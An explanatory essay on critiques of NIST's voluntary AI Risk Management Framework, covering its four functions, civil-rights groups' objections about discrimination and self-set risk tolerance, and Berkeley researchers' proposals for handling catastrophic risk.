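# Critiques of Voluntary AI Risk Management Frameworks from Fairness and Frontier-Safety Perspectives

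## What the NIST framework asks of organisations

A voluntary AI risk management framework is a published method for finding, measuring and reducing the harm an AI system may do. No law requires anyone to follow it, and by default nobody checks how well adopters follow it. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have all written such frameworks. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 26 January 2023.

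Civil-rights advocates think the NIST framework protects people too weakly against discrimination. Researchers who study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, think it contains too little about society-wide disasters. Both complaints stem from early choices by Congress and NIST.

### Origin and drafting

NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act, Congress ordered NIST's director to develop a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" within two years.

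The provision, now in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code, required NIST to offer methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. NIST also had to set common definitions for properties such as explainability, privacy, safety, fairness and bias, and to supply case studies. Congress barred it from requiring any particular technology product. The statute names fairness and bias, along with safety and security, but nothing in its list distinguishes a system that injures one person from one that endangers thousands.

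Drafting took about 18 months, from mid-2021. NIST issued a public request for information, held three workshops, and circulated a concept paper and then two full drafts. The first draft came out in March 2022, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) relayed the call for comments, which were due by 29 April. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The final text appeared 25 days after the two-year deadline. The launch had support from both parties, with the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House science committee taking part, according to NIST's bulletin that day (NIST, 2023).

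### Risk and trustworthiness

The first half of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains how to think about risk, and the second half sets out what to do about it. NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining them. Many risk managers multiply the two. Suppose one fault in a lending system has a 1-in-10 chance of causing 100 wrongful refusals, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 10,000. Multiplying gives ten expected refusals for each fault. The framework still allows a bank that fears a scandal to worry far more about the second.

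NIST counts a wide range of consequences, including benefits as well as harm to individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. It also acknowledges that risks may be hard to measure. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics, laboratory results may not hold in the field, and an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not show whether the risk is high or low.

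A system that deserves trust has, in NIST's account, seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is for, and keeps doing it under the conditions it will meet in use;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, or fails gracefully and recovers;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with it can find out about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results;
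- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what a given output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's control over information about themselves;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics. The seven can conflict. When data are sparse, for example, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy, and the reduction may be larger for some groups than for others. NIST tells organisations to measure such trade-offs and resolve them openly, but it does not rank the characteristics. It writes that the choice depends on "the values at play in the relevant context".

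### A loan-scoring model under the four functions

The practical half of the document consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each worded as an outcome that an organisation should achieve. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists them all. Because the list is abstract, this section uses the example of a hypothetical bank that wants a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default.

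Governing comes first, before the bank trains a model. The bank writes down which laws apply, especially lending-discrimination law, and decides how much scrutiny a model of this importance needs. It adds the model to an inventory of its AI systems, makes named staff responsible for it, and has senior executives take responsibility for the decision to use it. If it buys data from a credit bureau or software from a vendor, it needs a plan in case the supplier fails. NIST also asks for a team with varied backgrounds, a way for outsiders' criticism to reach the developers, and a procedure for retiring the model safely.

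Next the bank maps the context by recording what the model is for, who will use it and the consequences of mistakes. The bank may lend to someone who defaults, and lose money, or it may refuse someone who would have repaid, in which case most of the loss falls on the applicant. Loan officers use the model, but applicants have more at stake; NIST warns that the people a system harms are not always its direct users. The bank estimates the likelihood and size of each effect. It also documents the limits of the model's knowledge, which are serious in credit scoring because a bank sees whether its borrowers repaid but never learns whether the people it refused would have. NIST lists missing "ground truth" of this sort among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. After mapping, the bank makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.

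The bank then measures the risks, choosing metrics for the largest first and documenting any it cannot measure. It tests the model in conditions close to real lending, brings in assessors who did not build it, and evaluates it against each characteristic of trustworthiness. The subcategory on fairness calls only for the bank to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Suppose the testers run the model over past borrowers who repaid in full, and find that it would have refused 12% of those in one ethnic group and 20% in another. The bank satisfies the subcategory once the testers have documented that result.

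The last function, manage, covers how the bank responds to the gap. NIST names four possible responses to a high-priority risk. The bank can mitigate the risk, perhaps by retraining the model without the variable that drives the difference. It can avoid the risk by keeping its old scorecard, and NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives that use no AI. It can transfer some of the risk, for example through a contract under which the vendor pays for any claims. Or it can accept the risk and document what remains. After launch, the bank monitors the model, hears appeals, lets staff override scores, keeps the means to switch the model off, and reports errors to the people they affect.

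NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may take them in any order and choose only some categories. NIST does say that most users would start with governing and then mapping, and that they should repeat the functions as conditions change.

### Who decides how much risk is too much

NIST deliberately leaves open whether a gap between 12% and 20% is tolerable. The AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. This is the document's central design choice. Where regulations or sector guidelines already set risk criteria or limits, organisations should follow them. Where none exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves, although NIST does not define "reasonable", and then use the framework to manage risks against the limit they have chosen.

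NIST argues that acceptable risk varies too much between uses, and changes too much over time, for one document to set it. An error rate that nobody minds in a film recommender would be alarming in a cancer screen. This is a good argument against a single number for all AI, but a weaker one against limits for particular uses. NIST partly concedes the difficulty, acknowledging that a framework like this one may not be ready for use in some settings until people work out how to specify tolerances. The framework comes closest to setting its own limit in one sentence about halting work when risks are unacceptable, including catastrophic risks. Frontier-safety researchers later gave that sentence much attention.

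The first step of the instruction matters for the hypothetical bank because Congress has outlawed discrimination in lending, and that ban applies regardless of the AI RMF. Below the level of statute, the bank has less firm guidance than it would have had a few years ago. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in issuing new guidance on the models banks use. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on how examiners should review credit-scoring models. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promised that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it.

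In November the OCC (2026) added a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI of any kind since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The framework covers credit decisions but mainly concerns generative systems and agents, and it leaves conventional scoring models to the April guidance. It does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. A bank that follows NIST's advice to look for a limit in its sector's guidance will therefore find that this framework also leaves the limit to the bank.

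### The case for voluntary guidance

Congress specified that the framework be "voluntary" in the statute that ordered NIST to write it. NIST could hardly have made it mandatory anyway, because it is not a regulator. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, NIST does research, helps write standards, and supports data sets and testbeds, but has no power to inspect or fine companies.

Supporters see advantages in guidance, the first of which is flexibility. The same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a start-up with four employees, so NIST aimed to describe outcomes and let each organisation decide how to achieve them under the laws that apply where it operates. This flexibility also makes the framework vague, and an auditor would struggle to pass or fail a company against it. A bipartisan House task force on AI concluded in 2024 that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline"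 and is not a standards document, as FedScoop reported.

Guidance without penalties may also spread more widely than a rule would, since a company risks little by adopting it. On launch day, NIST published statements from organisations that had already committed to use or promote the framework. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, later told a House committee that his firm follows many of its recommendations, News From The States reported. This is decent evidence that companies read the framework and borrow from it, but it does not show whether their systems do less harm as a result. In 2023, NIST listed measuring the framework's effectiveness as future work.

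The argument that the framework provides a common vocabulary is stronger. An engineer, a lawyer and a compliance officer can mean different things by "bias" or "robust", and Congress had asked for shared definitions. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, describes a common language and structure as the framework's means of building trust in AI. Other bodies have built on the framework's terms, including the US Treasury, which adapted the framework for finance in 2026.

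Speed is the last of the usual arguments for voluntary frameworks. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Rafal Fryc of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes AI as changing faster than legislation can follow, as background to state legislatures' habit of pointing companies to voluntary frameworks. NIST can amend guidance without a vote in Congress. It called the AI RMF a living document, gave it version numbers, and promised a formal review by 2028 at the latest. It also published a Playbook of suggested actions, which it meant to revise far more often. Nearly four years after publication, however, the main text is still version 1.0. NIST is now revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The White House told the agency to do so in July 2025, according to a NIST notice above the online text of the framework's *Executive Summary* (2023). Most of the new material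 has come in companion documents.

### Profiles

The main kind of companion document is the profile, which applies the four functions to one sector, technology or use. NIST's examples in 2023 were profiles for hiring and fair housing. Some profiles cover something that many sectors share, such as large language models or cloud services. An organisation can also write a current profile, describing how it manages AI risk now, and a target profile, describing how it wants to. The hypothetical bank's current profile might record careful tests of accuracy but no way for a refused applicant to appeal. Its target profile would include an appeals process, and the difference between the two would give the bank a list of work to do. NIST encourages organisations to write and share profiles but prescribes no template.

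NIST announces two profiles on its framework page, neither of them about hiring or housing. One, from July 2024, covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The other covers critical infrastructure and was only a concept note in April 2026.

In February 2026 the US Treasury published a more detailed version of the framework for financial services, along with a glossary of AI terms. Its announcement, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, presents both as practical help. The law firm Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes a questionnaire on how far a firm has got with AI and a matrix of 230 control objectives, sorted by stage of adoption. An industry council quoted in American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* called the Treasury's version "an operationalization" of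 NIST's text. It is still guidance, but a compliance officer can do far more with 230 specific objectives than with NIST's 72 general outcomes.

### Two families of objection

Civil-rights critics object that the framework gives weak protection against discrimination to people such as an applicant whom a bank has refused. An organisation that follows it will study bias and record its findings, but NIST's passage on fairness sets no limit that the organisation must respect, and the applicant gains no right to see the findings.

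Frontier-safety critics object that the framework gives too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. The framework's method suits a system with a known use, such as a loan model. The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know how customers will use it, as NIST acknowledges, and so has no single context to map. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of a future one.

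Whatever the kind of harm, both groups also object that organisations set their own limits and nobody checks. Unless a court or regulator steps in under a separate law, the bank can document its gap of 12% against 20%, accept it, and truthfully tell the public that it uses the AI RMF. A model developer can do the same with a dangerous capability. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that effective risk management needs accountability and commitment from senior leaders, and that use of the AI RMF alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives".

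## Civil-rights groups' objections to the NIST framework, 2021 to 2024

Civil-rights groups began writing to NIST about AI in the summer of 2021, before the agency had published any draft of the AI RMF. Most of the early letters concerned a companion draft report on bias in AI, Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270), which NIST released for comment on 22 June 2021. NIST later took the framework's account of bias from that report, so the arguments in those letters bear on both documents. In 2022 two of the groups wrote again about the framework itself.

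### The first letters

On 10 September 2021 the National Fair Housing Alliance and more than 30 other organisations sent NIST a joint letter. Their central request, according to FedScoop's *Civil rights organizations want nondiscrimination steps laid out in NIST’s AI guidance*, was to widen the definition of "model risk" to include discriminatory outcomes. Bank supervisors use that term mainly for the losses a bank suffers when it relies on a faulty model. A lending model that turns away creditworthy Black applicants may cost the bank very little, and so look like a small risk. Michael Akinwumi, the alliance's chief tech equity officer, said that AI risk analysis had to work "hand in hand with discrimination risk analysis".

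The groups also wanted independent testers, a search for less discriminatory versions of each model, and as much public access to the results as possible. Their reason went back to the 1930s, when a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, mapped American cities and marked minority neighbourhoods in red as "hazardous". The Federal Housing Administration later used the maps to decide which mortgages to insure. A model trained on home valuations can reproduce that pattern without receiving an applicant's race.

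The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil-rights law organisation, signed the joint letter and sent its own in the same consultation. It wanted NIST to "unequivocally state that algorithmic discrimination is unlawful" and to tell developers that they have legal duties at every stage of a system's life. It urged NIST to seek out people with first-hand experience of AI bias, partly through field visits. It also asked NIST to widen the grounds on which a developer should abandon a system, especially one meant for the police.

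The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) responded to the same draft on 10 September, and two ACLU fellows, Grant and Xu, explained its position in an article a week later. NIST had identified more than 35 types of bias, many of them not technical, but concentrated on technical remedies. It recommended consulting "experts" and "end users", which leaves out people in jail awaiting trial, even though a risk score may influence whether a judge releases them. Grant and Xu argued that a developer who sets the line between high and low risk on such a score is making bail policy, often without scrutiny. They wanted neutral outsiders to audit these systems and publish the results, and suggested compensating people whom a tool had misjudged.

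NIST was meanwhile asking the public what the AI RMF should contain. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public-interest research group in Washington, replied on 19 August 2021, and Color Of Change, a racial-justice organisation, on 15 September. In *Comments of Color Of Change*, Rejouis (2021) demanded that firms suspend any AI they find to be discriminatory until they have removed the bias.

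One example was Jordan Crowley, a biracial patient with kidney disease. US patients become eligible for a transplant when their estimated kidney function falls below 20, and the formula for the estimate adjusted for race. The doctors entered Crowley as Black, which gave an estimate of 21. Entering Crowley as white would have given 17, low enough to qualify. The formula was working as designed, so a check for software faults would have found nothing.

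### How NIST defines bias and fairness

In March 2022, NIST published the final SP 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). It includes a section on the law, which Schwartz and colleagues say they wrote in response to public comments. The section distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone fares worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a group that shares such a trait. The section is a reminder to developers, "not as legal guidance", and the report disclaims any power to set a legal standard or provide a legal defence. LDF had wanted a plain statement that algorithmic discrimination is unlawful, but NIST provided a short summary of how courts measure it.

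The report sorts bias into three categories, all of which can affect a hiring tool. Systemic bias comes from an institution's ordinary procedures, which can favour some groups even when nobody is prejudiced. A firm that recruits through the friends of its mostly male staff will accumulate a mostly male record of past hires. Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors in data or calculation, such as a sample that does not represent the population. A model trained on the firm's records will have few examples of successful women to learn from. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use when they interpret information. A recruiter may trust the software's ranking too much. NIST said in its press release that human and systemic biases "figure significantly in the new version", which partly addressed the ACLU's complaint about technical remedies.

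All three categories reappear in section 3.7 of the AI RMF, which covers fairness. NIST says there that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity" and is hard to define because views of it differ between cultures and applications. It also warns that reducing bias does not guarantee fairness, since a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with disabilities. These points are sensible and go beyond a purely statistical approach. But the section sets no test or limit for fairness and does not mention discrimination law. For more on bias, NIST refers the reader to SP 1270.

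### What changed between the drafts

NIST gave fairness more prominence as it revised the framework. The first draft, from March 2022, listed "mitigation of harmful bias" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI but placed fairness and equity in a separate list of guiding principles. The second draft, from 18 August 2022, made "Fair – and Bias Is Managed" a characteristic, and the final version changed the wording to "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed". The change matters in practice because organisations are supposed to evaluate their systems against each characteristic.

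NIST also changed what it said about trust. In 2021, Grant and Xu had complained that NIST expected the public to trust AI more, when institutions ought to show that they deserved trust. In the second draft, NIST still claimed that cultivating trust would help preserve civil liberties. A reviewer at Avanade, an IT consultancy, commented on that sentence that "it's the other way around". In the final text, NIST wrote that managing risk makes systems more trustworthy and that public trust follows from this. NIST may have had several reasons for the change.

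In its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* on the second draft, dated 28 September 2022, EPIC praised NIST for covering risks to racial equity and for recommending impact assessments and regular checks for bias. But it said developers should also test for discriminatory effects when a system does not use race or sex, because other data can stand in for them. It cited Meta's advertising system, which allowed landlords to aim housing adverts at particular groups through proxies such as interests and zip codes. EPIC also urged NIST to condemn emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which it considers inherently inaccurate and biased.

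In a letter of 29 September, the ACLU (2022) argued that people affected by AI should help make decisions about it. One of its examples was software that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software predicted spending, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients in the past, they appeared less sick than white patients with the same needs. The ACLU thought that people involved in designing a tool could have warned that administrators would be tempted to use it this way.

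The drafts moved very little toward meeting that demand. The second draft gave affected people a "consultative role", a phrase the ACLU criticised. The final text drops the phrase and makes them a separate audience that "informs the primary audience", meaning the people who build and run the systems. Developers consult affected communities about assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk has less reason to ask them. The table compares the groups' main demands with the final framework.

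| Demand | Final framework, January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Say that algorithmic discrimination is unlawful (NAACP Legal Defense Fund) | No. Organisations should understand, manage and document their legal requirements. |
| Count discrimination as a risk (National Fair Housing Alliance and others) | Yes. Harm to individuals and groups counts, and organisations should evaluate fairness. |
| Make affected people decision-makers (ACLU) | Partly. They may give feedback and appeal, and NIST names them among those who can take part in design. |
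| Explain when to drop AI or not build it (ACLU) | Partly. Organisations should consider alternatives without AI and plan how to retire systems. |
| Condemn emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (EPIC) | No. |
| Add enforcement and penalties (EPIC) | No. |

NIST was more willing to expand the list of things an organisation should consider than to require it to act on them. It had no power to impose penalties, but EPIC reasonably warned that companies could ignore the guidance, or falsely claim to follow it, without consequences. The ACLU called it "unrealistic" to rely on voluntary adherence when a company had to decide whether to give up profits from a tool it had already invested in.

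When NIST released the final text, EPIC expected it to improve most businesses' practices but repeated its call for "regulation or legislation" in *NIST Releases First Final Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The same year, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, called for "enforceable rules of the road" for companies that develop or use AI. It did so in *NTIA Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*, addressed to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

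### Rights and risk tolerance

The most developed version of the civil-rights argument came from four members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a body of outside experts that advises the President. The committee had recommended in its first annual report that federal agencies adopt the AI RMF. The four members then asked in a paper how an agency could do so without violating anyone's rights. The paper, which the committee discussed on 12 September 2023, expressly did not represent the full committee's view.

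Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, began with NIST's decision not to prescribe risk tolerance. When the user is a federal agency, the government must set the tolerance, but it cannot choose any level it likes. They argued that civil rights have been a constitutive part of American citizenship since the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and that the Fourteenth Amendment and later statutes oblige the government to protect those rights. They quoted NIST's advice to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable, and said the government's commitment to civil rights must not waver when it decides what "unacceptable" means.

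Rights violations differ from ordinary risks because gains to other people do not weaken the victim's claim. Suppose a state agency buys fraud-detection software that saves it $10 million a year but wrongly stops the benefits of 200 families, mostly from one ethnic group. Because NIST's approach counts benefits as well as harms, the agency could weigh the savings against the cost of appeals and back payments and decide to keep using the software. If the software violates the families' rights, however, the savings do not justify the violation.

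The full committee adopted formal recommendations in October. In the first, published in NAIAC's *Implementing the NIST AI RMF with a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), the committee wrote that "AI cannot be used in ways that violate civil rights" and advised agencies to set their risk tolerance to meet that standard wherever civil rights are at stake. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, already forbids agencies to develop or fund AI that discriminates by race, colour or national origin. The committee also advised each agency to define algorithmic discrimination in its own field and to have enough technical staff to investigate it.

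NAIAC ruled out accepting a civil-rights violation because a system is useful, but it did not ask for zero risk. An agency cannot be certain in advance that a system will never discriminate, so the committee said the agency might use the best available technology to minimise the chance. If even that technology left too great a danger, the agency could decide not to use AI at all. Agencies could therefore still use risk management to deal with uncertainty about whether a violation would happen.

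This approach required no change to the AI RMF. NIST had told organisations to follow legal limits on risk where they exist, and the committee said that civil-rights law sets such limits. Its advice was not binding, and it addressed private companies only by saying that the government should enforce civil-rights law against them.

### A hiring tool that selects fewer women

Suppose an employer uses software to choose which applicants to interview, and it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.6. Under the US four-fifths rule, which Schwartz and colleagues quote from federal guidelines on employee selection, enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to select 240 women to reach 0.8.

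The gap is not a fluke. If the software favoured neither sex, every applicant would have about a 24% chance, and luck would rarely push the two rates more than four points apart. It would produce a 12-point gap less than once in a billion times. In other cases the two tests can disagree:

- An employer with ten applicants of each sex who picks three men and two women has a ratio of 0.67. It fails the four-fifths rule because of one person.
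- An employer with 100,000 applicants of each sex who picks 30% of the men and 29% of the women has a ratio of 0.97. It passes easily, although luck would almost never produce that gap.

Schwartz and colleagues explain that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a claimant must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

An employer that follows the AI RMF would take the same steps as the hypothetical bank. It would measure and document the ratio of 0.6, choose a response, and record any remaining risk. In 2021, Rejouis had proposed a similar check, in which firms would routinely compare their applicants with the people they select for interview.

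NIST lets the employer decide whether to use the ratio or another measure, and how low a ratio is too low. It says people should use their judgement to set "the precise threshold values". The framework does not require the employer to tell the 820 women it rejected about the result. A hiring profile could fill these gaps, but NIST has not announced one.

The evidence is mixed on whether an employer can rely on its recruiters to correct hiring software. The ACLU cited research finding that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes reduced the racial disparities that would have resulted from simply following a scoring tool. Rejouis cited reporting that Amazon managers could overrule automatic dismissals of warehouse workers but rarely did.

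Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a woman rejected for a job can bring a disparate-impact claim without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. She must show the disparity and identify the practice that causes it. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If it does, she can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its purpose.

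Suppose the software marks people down for career gaps, which would disadvantage many mothers. The employer tests a version that ignores the gaps. This version finds equally good recruits, still selects 300 men, and now selects 250 women, for a ratio of 0.83. If the employer kept the original version anyway, it would have a poor defence in court. Under the AI RMF alone, it could document both versions and keep the original.

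The Title VII procedure also qualifies NAIAC's argument, because disparate-impact law lets an employer keep a practice that harms one group more than another if the employer has a good enough reason. The law therefore involves some weighing too. But an applicant can take the employer to court, where it must justify the gap, whereas a user of the AI RMF has to justify its decisions only to itself. The idea that no benefit can excuse a violation fits intentional discrimination better.

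The law also has a weakness, because a woman cannot easily challenge a disparity she does not know about. Rejouis pointed out that most people are unlikely to learn that an employer used AI at all, let alone that it was biased. An employer that follows the AI RMF produces the evidence but keeps it. A cautious lawyer might even advise against running a bias test, since the results could help a claimant. That is a strong argument for making bias tests compulsory, even if every employer that now follows the framework does so in good faith.

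### How well the objections stand up

NIST's simplest defence is that it tells organisations to obey the law, and nothing in the AI RMF permits an employer to accept a risk that Title VII forbids. NIST also had reason to avoid the sentence LDF wanted, because not every disparity an algorithm produces is unlawful and a standards agency has no authority to decide which ones are.

But the instruction protects people only as far as the law does, and in 2023 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights described large gaps in federal law. Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act cover disparate impact, but other statutes, including the one against discrimination in hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, cover only intentional discrimination. The coalition noted that no federal civil-rights statute would stop an online shop from charging women higher prices.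 Where the law has such gaps, a company that follows NIST's advice sets its own limit. The defence has weakened further since 2025, as the federal government has pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact rules.

NIST has better grounds for refusing to choose a single measure of fairness, because reasonable measures conflict. Suppose that, at the employer with the ratio of 0.6, 400 of the men and 240 of the women hold a licence the job requires. If everyone the software selects holds the licence, it has chosen 75% of the qualified men and 75% of the qualified women. It treats the sexes equally by that measure but fails the four-fifths rule. To reach a ratio of 0.8 while still selecting 75% of the qualified men, it would have to select all 240 qualified women. The software cannot satisfy both measures while the two groups differ so much in how many hold the licence.

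Federal agencies already had a rule of thumb for hiring, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 does not necessarily prove discrimination, but it can oblige the employer to justify its requirements, for example by showing that a job really requires a licence.

A ratio alone would not be enough either. Schwartz and colleagues note that disability claims often depend on whether a test screened out a particular person because of a disability. An employer could equalise pass rates between groups and still screen out a blind applicant with a video game that measures reaction time. The broad wording of section 3.7 covers that case.

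Some in industry also objected to the framework. *ATP at Odds with the National Institute of Standards and Technology* sets out the complaints of the Association of Test Publishers, a trade body whose members produce tests and assessments. The association had commented on the proposed framework in March 2022, and its lawyer, Alan Thiemann, found that NIST had taken little of its advice. Thiemann noted that NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain specific controls that a company can check itself against, while the AI RMF does not. NIST had also not sorted uses into low, moderate and high risk or responded to the association's proposed profile for its industry.

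Civil-rights groups had made similar requests. EPIC objected when NIST moved examples out of the second draft and into outside resources, arguing that small firms would not know what counted as compliance. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-signatories had praised the European Union's draft AI law for grading systems by intended use and treating credit scoring as high-risk. Both sides thought the framework was too vague to follow with confidence.

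EPIC and the test publishers disagreed about enforcement. EPIC wanted precise guidance so that regulators could punish companies for ignoring it. The test publishers wanted a workable national standard partly because they feared that states would otherwise impose "overly burdensome" rules. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in hiring and other important decisions.

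## The Berkeley proposals on catastrophic risk

In September 2021, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, answered the same NIST request for information that had drawn letters from EPIC and Color Of Change. It wrote about harm on the scale of a whole society, while civil-rights groups were writing about lending, hiring and policing. The group included Anthony Barrett, a visiting scholar at the university's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity; Jessica Newman, who ran the center's AI Security Initiative; Brandie Nonnecke, who directed the policy lab at CITRIS, a University of California research institute; and two colleagues. They recommended ways to reduce risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and the risk of global catastrophe, according to CITRIS's *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*.

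### How catastrophic risk entered the framework

At first NIST seemed receptive. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, published in December 2021, includes a short passage on "catastrophic risks to society". NIST advised anyone addressing such risks to consider the combined danger from unlikely but severe events. It also mentioned the need to ensure the "alignment" of increasingly powerful systems, meaning roughly that they pursue the goals their designers intend.

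NIST had dropped the passage by the first full draft, three months later. It still listed large-scale harm to the financial system among its examples and wrote that for some systems the question is whether to build them at all, but it did not mention catastrophe.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, asked NIST on 28 April to restore the passage, word for word if necessary. Dan Hendrycks was then a doctoral student in Berkeley's AI lab. The group pointed out that the idea was not new to NIST, whose 2012 guide to information-security risk already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect". They also objected to NIST's promise that the framework would respond to new risks as they emerged instead of listing known risks in advance. Although learning as you go is sensible when an organisation can recover from its mistakes, they argued that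 it is inadequate for events that people have already identified as catastrophic and irreversible.

GovAI, a research group based in Oxford, also asked NIST to put more emphasis on low-probability, high-impact risks, "especially catastrophic risks to society". A commenter made the same request to NIST anonymously, then summarised the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022).

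The sentence that frontier-safety researchers now cite first appeared in the second draft, of 18 August 2022. In it, NIST wrote that development and deployment should stop where harm is imminent or already occurring, or where "catastrophic risks are present", but did not mention alignment. The timing suggests that the letters helped, although NIST had itself raised the subject earlier and then dropped it.

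NIST made two changes to the sentence for the final version. In the August draft it applied to a system that presents "the highest risk", and in the January 2023 version it applied to one with "unacceptable negative risk levels". The new trigger is better, since even a company with only harmless systems has one that ranks highest. The August draft also called for a halt until the developer had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, while in the final text, work "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This change made the sentence weaker, because in NIST's vocabulary an organisation can manage a risk by accepting it.

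### What the sentence leaves undefined

The sentence covers development as well as deployment, so it applies to a model that a company is still training or uses only in-house. It is therefore stricter than a rule about releasing products, but it is hard to know when it applies.

Suppose a developer finds, partway through training, that its model gives some useful help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Its staff put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 1,000 a year, while an outside biologist puts it at 1 in 50. NIST refers to the risks that "the organization determines to be highest", so the developer can use its own estimate and disregard the biologist's.

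NIST also does not explain how to tell whether a catastrophic risk is "present". A risk is a chance of harm, so on a literal reading any chance above zero is enough, and most work on frontier models would have to stop. Very little work would stop on a looser reading, in which the risk is present only once somebody has shown that the model can do the dangerous thing from start to finish. NIST does not define "catastrophic" either. It sets no threshold to separate a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 50 risk, and it lets the developer judge when it has managed the risk well enough to resume. Some developers have since published their own safety frameworks that try to fill the gap.

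### The 2022 guidance

The Berkeley group assumed that NIST lacked the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk, so it wrote some itself. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered four pieces of text that could go straight into the framework, along with a list of harder topics for later. The group wanted each piece to be clear and affordable, to fit companies' existing risk procedures, and to stay useful for about ten years. After NIST published version 1.0, the group revised the paper to link each piece to the framework's numbered outcomes. It credited NIST with prompting organisations to think about risks to society, but found that the framework mostly acknowledged the challenge of catastrophic risk rather than giving detailed guidance on it.

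The first proposal addresses foreseeable misuse with a method from cybersecurity, where a "misuse case" is a way that an attacker or an ordinary user could do harm with a system, whether on purpose or by accident. A developer lists such cases with help from its security staff and notes whether each is an attack on the AI system or a use of the system to attack someone else. It enters the cases in its ordinary risk records, then decides which uses to forbid. It repeats the exercise at major milestones, and at least once a year. When OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model in 2019, it similarly listed likely misuses, and the list apparently influenced which applications it later banned for GPT-3. The method helps when a developer cannot know how customers will use its model.

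The most distinctive piece is about catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues tell organisations not to confine themselves to the likeliest scenarios, and not to ignore a scenario because they cannot yet measure its probability or its effects. To rate the harm, they borrow a five-step scale, from "very low" to "very high", from NIST's 2012 security guide. They then add features of an AI system that could lead to disaster for society:

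- Many essential services depend on the same model, so that one flaw could disable hospitals, banks and power companies together.
- Small harms build up over time, or an unlikely event becomes likely over many years. A 1% chance each year comes to about 26% over 30 years.
- The same bias affects a large share of the population.
- The system has many high-impact uses beyond the intended one, or can help to improve the most advanced AI systems.
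- The system pursues a badly chosen goal, as when a social-media feed maximises engagement and so promotes extremist content.

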